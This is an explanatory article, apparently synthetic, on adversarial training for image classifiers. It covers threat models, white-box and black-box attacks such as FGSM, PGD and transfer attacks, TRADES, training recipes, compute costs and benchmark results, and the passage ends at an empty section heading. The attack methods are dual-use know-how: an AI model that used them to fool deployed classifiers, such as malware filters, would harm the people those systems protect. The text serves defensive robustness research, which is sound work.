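# Adversarial training as a defence, and why robustness to white-box attacks does not guarantee robustness to black-box attacks

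## What adversarial training defends against, and how white-box and black-box robustness are related

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust to inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for alterations that fool the current model, and the model trains on those altered inputs paired with the correct answers. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which still provide most of the controlled evidence, and later applied it to chat models, game-playing models and tool-using assistants.

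There are two broad kinds of attack on such a model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack has no access to them and works from the model's outputs, or from other models that resemble it. A model that passes a white-box test can still fail against a black-box attack. Passing the first would rule out the second if the test found every error that exists, but a test result covers only the errors that were found.

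### Classifiers, loss and small alterations

An image classifier is a function C that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image is represented by three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 200 by 200 pixel image has 120,000 numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute a probability for every label, and C(x) is the most probable label. The result also depends on the model's weights, θ, which training adjusts.

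The loss L(θ, x, y) is close to zero when the model gives the true label y nearly all the probability, and it grows as probability moves to other labels. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with a low average loss can still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input. In neural networks, inputs with a high loss often lie very close to inputs that the model classifies correctly.

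An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which the alteration δ stays within stated limits and the classifier's output C(x + δ) is not the correct label y. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the model classify the unaltered image correctly, since otherwise the attacker has no correct prediction to change. Not every paper includes this condition.

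The limits usually take the form ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the alteration. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number in the image. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the alteration, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit restricts this total but lets the attacker choose how to distribute the changes. For the image with 120,000 numbers, a change of 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 10.9. Within the same length, an attacker could instead turn only 118 of the numbers from darkest to brightest, which the ℓ∞ limit would forbid. Because the two limits allow different alterations, robustness under one does not guarantee robustness under the other.

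The best-known adversarial example dates from 2014, and the network in it is long obsolete. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each number in the image, the gradient shows whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. They kept only the sign and moved every number by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

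x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, it changed the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The picture often appears in reviews, such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), and in textbooks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reprints it with the network's confidence in the gibbon label, 99.3%.

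Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change to an image can have such a large effect. The model's score is the sum of each input number times a weight. If the attacker shifts each of n numbers by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by ε·m·n. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large the image is, but its effect on the score grows with n. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because about as many of its shifts help the right label as hurt it, so a model's accuracy on noisy images is a poor guide to its accuracy on adversarial ones.

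Adversarial training aims at the worst alteration that the limits allow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write S for the perturbation set, meaning all the alterations the attacker may make, and replace the ordinary loss on an image with the largest loss anywhere in that set:

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

If this quantity is small enough, the model classifies every allowed version of the image correctly, however clever the attacker is. The guarantee covers only S. It would also be useful where nobody is attacking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find one.

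### What a threat model has to state

A claim that a model is robust is meaningless unless it specifies the attacker. Carlini and colleagues treat this specification, called the threat model, as part of the defence, because without it either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could. They divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. When comparing white-box and black-box attackers, it helps to list the budget separately.

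An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) equals a label the attacker chose beforehand. In many applications, the attacker benefits from only one kind of error. A malware distributor, for example, wants the filter to classify a malicious program as harmless, not the reverse.

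The perturbation set should contain changes that preserve the correct answer. For images, a small ε does this well enough, but a large one makes the test meaningless. Carlini and colleagues note that with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, since the altered program only has to keep working. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to measure and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail against real attackers, who face looser constraints.

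Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security research, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender can reveal to the attacker or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the random choices the model makes at test time, and, if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may send queries and what the system returns. According to the paper, a convincing threat model grants the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

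An attacker's budget is the computing time, money and queries they can use. It is hard to justify assuming a tight budget for a white-box attacker. As Carlini and colleagues remark, few real attackers can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, and slowing an attack from one second to ten gains the defender nothing. A limit on queries is easier to justify, because providers restrict how many requests a customer may send in a given time, charge for them, and may block a customer who uploads thousands of near-copies of one picture. Published black-box attacks have often used more than 100,000 queries on a single image.

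### From full weights to no queries at all

Access comes in degrees, and "black-box" covers several of them.

| Access to the target | What the attacker gets | Usual way of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The exact gradient for any input | Follow the gradient |
| Output scores | Probabilities for all labels, or for the top few | Try changes and keep those that lower the right label's score |
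| Labels only | The winning label | Start from an image the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original |
| No queries | Nothing before the real attempt | Build adversarial examples on a substitute model and send them over |

The three lower rows condense a classification from *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. An attacker in the first row has the weights and can compute the whole gradient with a single backward pass through the network. An attacker in the second row sees only scores and can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, but each estimate takes 120,001 queries for the picture of 200 by 200 pixels, according to Mucsányi and colleagues. Practical score-based attacks therefore use search methods that need fewer queries. The bottom row describes someone who emails malware to a company and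 never sees how the filter classified it. Such an attacker depends on a substitute model, which the attacker trains or borrows to stand in for the target.

Suya and colleagues also sort attackers by the data they hold, a grouping independent of the categories in the table. An attacker who cannot query the target but has its training data can build a close substitute, and may well be more dangerous than one who has no data and can send only a few queries. Some black-box attackers can also query the model without limit. This is the case for customers who receive a model inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that hides the weights from the machine's owner.

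The table ranks attackers by what they could achieve, since anyone who sees the scores also sees the winning label and can ignore the rest. Actual attacks do not always follow this ranking. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries. They adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where the attacker sees only the winning label and its probability, and over most of the query range an attack that used the label alone did better. Few researchers had worked on the partial-score setting (the survey found one attack designed for it), so the attacker with more information had less effective methods available.

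Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights private, so the lower rows describe the attackers they mostly face. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) describe white-box security as the stronger notion and the ideal, and black-box security as a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models.

### Why a white-box score is an upper bound

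For a fixed model, goal and perturbation set S, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. A white-box attacker has the weights, so they can run a copy of the model that returns the same scores and labels as the real service, and carry out any query attack on it in private, with no rate limit. They can also train or download any substitute model that a black-box attacker might use. If S contains no adversarial example for a given image, neither attacker can succeed on that image.

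Carlini and colleagues conclude that a white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". This is true of an ideal evaluation, which would cover every method an attacker could use. No real evaluation covers them all, and a typical white-box test uses only one or two gradient methods. Carlini and colleagues recognise this and tell testers to add transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients.

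Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Write R(a) for the robust accuracy under an attack a that stays within S, and R* for the worst-case accuracy, the share classified correctly under every alteration in S. An image classified correctly under every alteration in S is also classified correctly under a, so R* ≤ R(a) for every such attack. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the worst case. Computing R* would mean checking the whole of S for each image, which Doldo and colleagues describe as intractable in general, so testers can only run stronger attacks to try to lower the bound. It is hard to decide how long to run an attack. On an undefended network of a standard type, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three gradient steps to fool the network, but some images required thousands.

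An ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of average loss, and adding images makes the estimate more precise. Uesato and colleagues show that the loss under a particular attack can underestimate the worst-case loss but not overestimate it, because the attack may miss the most damaging inputs. Adding test images doesn't reduce this error. Only a stronger attack or a mathematical proof that gives a lower bound on accuracy for the images in question can reduce it.

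*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats measured white-box robustness as an upper bound on worst-case robustness and a conservative lower bound on robustness to less informed attackers, who "should not be stronger" than an adaptive white-box attacker. The upper bound follows from the definitions. The lower bound depends on the expectation that the white-box attack was strong, and it failed in one of the earliest experiments on adversarial training. On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues then tested the adversarially trained network on adversarial examples made on the original network, and it got 19.6% of them wrong. The attack without access to the new network's weights did slightly more damage than the attack with access.

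### One hundred images

Average accuracy can hide images that a model classifies correctly under a white-box attack but not under a black-box one, even when the white-box attack looks stronger overall. Suppose a tester runs two attacks with the same perturbation set on 100 images. The model classifies 60 correctly under a white-box attack and 70 under a transfer attack, which makes its adversarial examples on a substitute model. A report that gave only these totals would put robust accuracy at 60%. But an image-by-image comparison shows that the transfer attack caused errors on 8 of the 60 images classified correctly under the white-box attack, so the model withstands both attacks on only 52.

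| | Correct under transfer attack | Wrong under transfer attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under white-box attack | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Wrong under white-box attack | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Only 52 images withstood both attacks, so worst-case accuracy is at most 52%. This number can't be worked out from the totals alone, because with 60 and 70 survivors, anywhere from 30 to 60 images could have survived both. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and then average over images. Adding a third attack could only lower the count of 52 or leave it unchanged.

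The white-box attack missed the adversarial versions of the 8 images even though they lie inside S, where it could have found them. According to Carlini and colleagues, the strongest single attack often comes very close to the joint figure in practice, so a gap of 8 points would be a reason to distrust the white-box attack and find out why it failed on those images.

### Where the inference breaks

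Gains in white-box robustness often carry over to black-box attacks. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the strongest black-box attack compared, a query attack called Square, fooled an ordinary model on 79.04% of attempts and a model with simple adversarial training on 16.06%. However, inferring black-box robustness from a white-box score can fail in three ways.

The white-box attack used to test a model may have been weak, for example because the model's gradients were misleading (gradient masking), so a black-box attacker can find errors that the test missed. The black-box attacker may also use a different perturbation set. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a model that withstands every small ℓ∞ change can still fail when the whole picture is shifted by one pixel. Finally, a test with full access to the model may show a larger gain from adversarial training than the gain against attackers who have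 only a few queries. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) reports a network on which adversarial training multiplied the ℓ2 change that a white-box attack needed by about 17, and the change that label-only attackers needed by a smaller factor.

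## Training a model against strong attacks, step by step

Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst-case loss, the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set S, small on average. Mądry and colleagues write the task as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y, in practice those in the training set. The maximum is the inner problem, in which the attacker finds the most damaging alteration of a given image while the weights stay fixed. The minimum is the outer problem, which is to find the weights that perform best when every image is altered in this way. The most damaging alterations change whenever the weights do, so if an algorithm made all its adversarial examples before training, they would soon stop fooling the model.

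Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to papers that the statistician Abraham Wald wrote in 1939 and 1945. Earlier defences approximated this objective. FGSM is a rough, one-step way to solve the inner problem, and training on FGSM examples would solve the whole problem if the loss were a linear function of the image within S.

### One training batch

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". On the scale from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues allowed each number in an image to change by at most 8. Their algorithm does the following with every batch:

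1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Add a different random amount between −8 and +8 to every number in every image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the images, leaving the weights alone, and move each number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any number that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
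6. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

Steps 2 to 5 are projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in S and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection in step 4. (It is "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) Suppose a number in the original image is 100 and the random start puts it at 105. Two steps upwards take it to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the sign of the gradient then flips, the next step takes it to 106. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it can't correct its course like this.

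The attack starts from a new random point each time an image comes up in training, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting it several times within a batch.

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so a search as simple as PGD might not get near the maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist, and an attacker who doesn't follow gradients could conceivably find one.

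### A linear model, where the maximum is exact

For a linear classifier, one can solve the inner problem by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, so the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the attacker tries to minimise the margin.

As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker does most harm by shifting every input number by the full ε, here δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Each shift lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, which gives

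worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Lecture notes from MIT derive the same shift of ε‖w‖₁ for linear regression.

This example uses w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and y = +1. The margin on the unaltered input is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, and ‖w‖₁ is 3.5. The last column below uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)).

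| ε | Worst input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 | 0.72 |

The classifier misclassifies the input once ε exceeds 1.0/3.5, or about 0.286. A single FGSM step finds the exact worst input here because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, the signs change as the image changes, which is why PGD needs several steps.

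In the same example, suppose ε is 0.3 and the update adds half of the worst input to w, leaving b at zero. The new weights are (2.1, −0.75, 0.55). The worst margin rises from −0.05 to 0.10, so the classifier now withstands the attack, and the margin on the unaltered input rises to 1.12. Ordinary training would add half of the unaltered input, giving the weights (2.25, −0.9, 0.7). This would raise the ordinary margin more, to 1.225, but the worst margin only to 0.07. It would also increase ‖w‖₁ to 3.85, whereas the adversarial update reduces it to 3.4, mostly by shrinking a weight that helped the attacker.

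### Which gradient the weights should follow

The altered image depends on the weights, since PGD used them to compute it. The update in step 6 nevertheless treats the image as fixed when computing the weight gradient. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is correct.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one alteration δ* attains the maximum, the theorem gives

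∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights may slightly shift the worst alteration, δ*. But because δ* already maximises the loss, in the simplest cases this shift changes the loss by much less than the change in the weights does directly. In the linear example, the derivative of the worst margin with respect to wᵢ is y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ). At ε = 0.3 the derivatives are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), which equal the worst input, and treating that input as fixed gives the same result.

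Neural networks violate the conditions in several ways. For example, many contain units with a kink in their response, such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks are harmless in practice because training will almost never land exactly on one.

A bigger problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the point found is the true maximum. The update then reduces the loss on that adversarial example, though perhaps not on the worst one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight gradient can be misleading when the attack stops far below the maximum, and that practitioners generally stop it early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says the theorem doesn't strictly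 apply but that the training seems to work anyway, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

The theorem is also less helpful when several alterations tie for the maximum. In its general form, it gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h as the largest value of h·∇θL over the tied alterations. Moving against the gradient at only one of them can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Latorre and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, with a counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' inference that such a step must lower the loss.

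An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose two alterations tie for the highest loss, and the weight gradients are (1, 0) at the first and (−2, 1) at the second. Moving against the first gradient, in the direction (−1, 0), lowers the loss at the first alteration at rate 1 but raises the loss at the second at rate 2, so the worst case gets worse. Moving along the first gradient also raises the worst case. In their proof, Mądry and colleagues checked only this second movement and assumed that the opposite one would lower the loss. The direction (−1, −3) lowers both losses at rate 1, but finding it requires both gradients.

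Latorre and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses several adversarial examples at once to look for the steepest direction. On CIFAR-10 it made models robust faster in the early stages of training. However, they found that ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a network's internal values), which they say current theory can't explain. The usual update has some theoretical motivation, but the main reason to trust it is that it works in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training.

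### Perturbation size and attack steps

The first step is to choose ε. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger limit covers more attacks, but the network may still be vulnerable to attacks just above it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply against attacks slightly larger than that.

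A large ε can also make the labels wrong. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked three team members and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 test images that fooled their best model at 8/255. From the answers, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the object in the label, and some clearly showed a different one. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training produce such images too. If so, the model is learning partly from wrong labels. The study was small and most of the participants were not independent, but it suggests that 8/255 is already near the upper end of what makes sense for images this small.

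The number of steps and their size together determine how far the attack can move each pixel value. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a value by 20/255, and its allowed range is only 16/255 wide, so the attack can reach any corner of S from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, which can cover 14/255, enough from most starting points. More steps approximate the inner maximum better, but with diminishing returns, since the loss in their experiments levelled off after a few steps. A single step can be enough when ε is small and the loss is nearly linear. With a larger ε, training with a single step can produce a model that withstands the one-step attack but almost no others.

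### Model size and clean images

A robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one, because it has to keep the whole region around each image on the correct side. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of networks on handwritten digits, doubling the size each time. Under PGD training, the small networks predicted the same digit for every image, although they could learn to classify accurately under ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 43.7% to 45.8%.

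For a given training budget, a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. With high-quality data, they found that the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder was too large and trained on too little data. With the same training budget, a model with less than a third of its parameters beat it by about one percentage point. An even smaller model would take less compute to run, and they estimate that halving the best model size requires only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

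Another choice is whether to include unaltered, or "clean", images in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean images and their FGSM versions equal weight, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images. The argument for leaving clean images out is that each one already belongs to S, so a model with a low worst-case loss must also do well on it. But training rarely gets the worst-case loss that low, and a model that does poorly on altered images may also lose accuracy on clean ones. Including clean images protects that accuracy, but it moves the weights away from those that minimise the worst-case loss.

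### The TRADES loss

Most recent recipes handle this trade-off with TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has one term for accuracy on the clean image and another for how much the prediction can change within S:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. For lists p and q, it is the sum of pₖ·log(pₖ/qₖ) over all labels k, and it is zero only when the lists are identical. The number β sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy.

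Suppose there are two labels and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. The ordinary loss on the clean image is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. The divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With β = 5, the total is about 1.24, and over 90% of it comes from the change in the prediction. The model still classifies both images correctly, but training on this loss pushes the two predictions closer together.

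The correct label appears only in the first term, so the attack searches for the alteration that changes the prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was right. With TRADES, the attack must start from a randomly displaced copy of the image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the unaltered image and its gradient there is zero.

### Weight averaging and synthetic images

During adversarial training, robustness on test images often starts to decline while the training loss is still falling, a problem known as robust overfitting. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that accuracy on clean images can remain stable throughout. Someone who tracks only clean accuracy and training loss could therefore miss the decline. A simple precaution is to set some images aside, attack them regularly during training,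 and keep the version of the model that is most accurate on the attacked images.

Weight averaging also helps. Alongside the current weights θ, the algorithm keeps a running average θ̄ and updates it after every batch:

θ̄ ← τ·θ̄ + (1 − τ)·θ

The finished model uses θ̄. With τ = 0.995, θ̄ averages over roughly the last 200 updates. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a standard small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD, with and without averaging, and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard fixed set of four attacks. Averaging raised accuracy under attack from 44.3% to 50.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. It added only about 1% to the training time.

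More training data also helps, and it can be synthetic. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, can learn from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then produce millions of new labelled ones. In the results that Huang and colleagues collected, accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.3% without synthetic images, 63.4% with 1 million and 67.3% with 20 million. The extra data may not explain the whole gain, because the runs with more images were also much longer and the run without synthetic images used a somewhat different network. Bartoldson and colleagues compared seven sets of synthetic images and found that adding more images helped less when their quality was poor.

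Pan and Yao argue that training on hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the line between training and test data and make a model look more robust than it is. They exclude synthetic data from their benchmark, which makes it better for comparing training algorithms, but its models perform well below the best available.

### A recipe in full

Bartoldson and colleagues used the following settings for CIFAR-10, most of which they took from a 2023 recipe by Wang and colleagues.

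| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 |
| Attack during training | 10 PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start |
| Loss | TRADES with β = 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 (the target gives the correct label slightly less than full probability) |
| Model | WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers; depth 94 and width factor 16 for the best result |
| Data | 1 real image for every 7 synthetic ones; 500 million synthetic images for the best result |
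| Batch size | 1,024 for datasets of up to 10 million images, 2,048 for larger ones |
| Learning rate | 0.3 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million, 0.1 for 300 million, on a cyclic schedule with cosine annealing |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005 |
| Weight averaging | τ = 0.995 |

The best model trained this way classified 73.7% of test images correctly under AutoAttack.

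In 2026, Huang and colleagues kept the core of this recipe, using the same ten-step attack and the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10. For some runs they replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other. They trained it with the newer Lion optimiser, a batch size of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.5.

The main addition is a second use for the diffusion model. While the classifier processes an altered image, the frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of the clean one. An extra loss term, with a weight of 1.2, pushes the classifier's internal representation to resemble the diffusion model's. With 50 million synthetic images, the term raised clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.0%. The gains were small but appeared on every dataset and network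 tested, and the term added only about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, where every step takes far more compute, Huang and colleagues used three attack steps, a limit of 4/255 and β = 10. They started with networks that had already learned general visual features from DINOv3, a method that needs no labels, and trained all the weights for another 100 passes through the data. When they replaced the diffusion model's representations in the extra loss term with DINOv3 features, training collapsed within the first few passes, even after they reduced the term's weight to 0.1.

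### What the attack steps cost

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations in one training iteration, using a forward pass through the network as the unit. An ordinary iteration takes about 3 units: 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the weights and the network's internal values.

Each attack step needs a forward pass, which takes 1 unit of compute, and a backward pass, which takes only about 1 unit because it skips the weight gradients. Ten steps therefore take 20 units. TRADES needs one more forward pass before the attack to get the prediction on the clean image. The weight update then needs two forward passes, one on the clean image and one on the altered image, and a backward pass over both that takes 4 units. The total is 20 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 27 units, nine times the compute of ordinary training.

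By the same count, PGD training without TRADES takes 2 units of computation per attack step plus the usual 3. An iteration with ten attack steps therefore takes nearly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one, while an iteration with three steps takes three times as much, which is why training on ImageNet uses short attacks.

The long training runs multiply this computation. Huang and colleagues report about 2 minutes per epoch for CIFAR and 20 minutes for ImageNet on four NVIDIA H100 processors. At that speed, a CIFAR-10 run of 2,000 epochs takes nearly three days, and 100 epochs on ImageNet take about 33 hours. Each additional value of β or ε tested means repeating most of this training.

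### Cheaper schemes

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates the attack with almost no extra computation. The backward pass that computes the weight gradients already covers nearly the whole network, and extending it to the input also gives the gradient for the image. The algorithm uses the weight gradients to update the weights and the image gradient to update the alteration, and repeats this several times on the same batch. It makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. The drawback is that the alteration is always slightly out of date, since each step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update.

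YOPO, another scheme from 2019, reduces the computation needed for the attack itself. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) explains that YOPO uses an approximation based on the first layer to avoid backpropagating through the full network at each attack step.

A third approach is to take only one attack step and try to prevent the collapse that this can cause. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, do this by adjusting the size of the step. Their method compares the image gradient before the step with the gradient after it, which the weight update provides at almost no extra cost. If the two agree, the loss is nearly linear and a large step is safe. If they disagree, a large step could overshoot the peak, so the method shortens it. The formula for the largest step is

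α* = α₀ / (1 − r)

where r measures the agreement and equals 1 when the two gradients are identical. Teymourian and colleagues set α₀ to 0.02 and cap the step at twice ε. At ε = 8/255, no agreement (r = 0) gives a step of about 5/255, r = 0.5 gives about 10/255, and anything above roughly 0.68 gives the maximum of 16/255. The method then draws a random step for each number in the image, between zero and α*. To save time, it applies the step size from one batch to the next, on the assumption that the network has barely changed in between.

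The method used the same settings on every dataset. This is an advantage because many trial runs to find the settings would use up the compute that the method saves. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a model trained with it kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a popular one-step method with added noise fell to 1.9%.

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty schemes on CIFAR-10 with the same network, the same 100 epochs and no synthetic data. These are some of their results:

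| Training method | Time (seconds) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| Free | 1,979 | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| One step from a random start | 1,902 | 77.7% | 43.1% |
| NuAT, one step with a penalty on unstable outputs | 2,937 | 81.0% | 50.1% |
| LIET, one step with label information removed | 2,605 | 80.7% | 50.0% |

The best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of PGD in well under half the time. The simplest one is much less dependable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points in AutoAttack accuracy over three runs, against 0.2 or less for NuAT and LIET. On these numbers, NuAT or LIET looks like a better choice than free training when compute is limited, though the comparison covers one small network and the ranking could change on a larger one.

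Training can also be made faster without reducing the attack to a single step. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) proposes running PGD only on the images that matter most, such as those close to the decision boundary. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this cut the computation needed for the attacks by up to two thirds with about the same robustness. Stopping the attack early on images that already fool the model also saves time, but the resulting examples can be too weak for the model to learn much from.

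PGD has to take its steps one after another, because each starts where the last one ended. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces this loop with a single, more compute-intensive forward computation and one weight gradient. In the tests, an epoch took as long as one of PGD training with about 2.8 steps, so the method is faster than PGD training with three or more steps but slower than with one or two.

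For large pretrained models, memory can be as much of a constraint as time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, which greatly reduces the number of values the optimiser has to track. It doesn't remove the attack steps, so developers who use it for adversarial training still have to run them all or combine LoRA with one of the faster attacks.

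## How much white-box robustness the training buys, and what it costs

Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under white-box attack, but many errors remain. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. Their PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they ran. These figures understate the gain, because the PGD-trained network was tested against the harder attack.

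The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Even the wider network classified only 45.8% of images correctly under PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues still thought that secure networks were "within reach", and invited other researchers to attack theirs.

### CIFAR-10 since 2017

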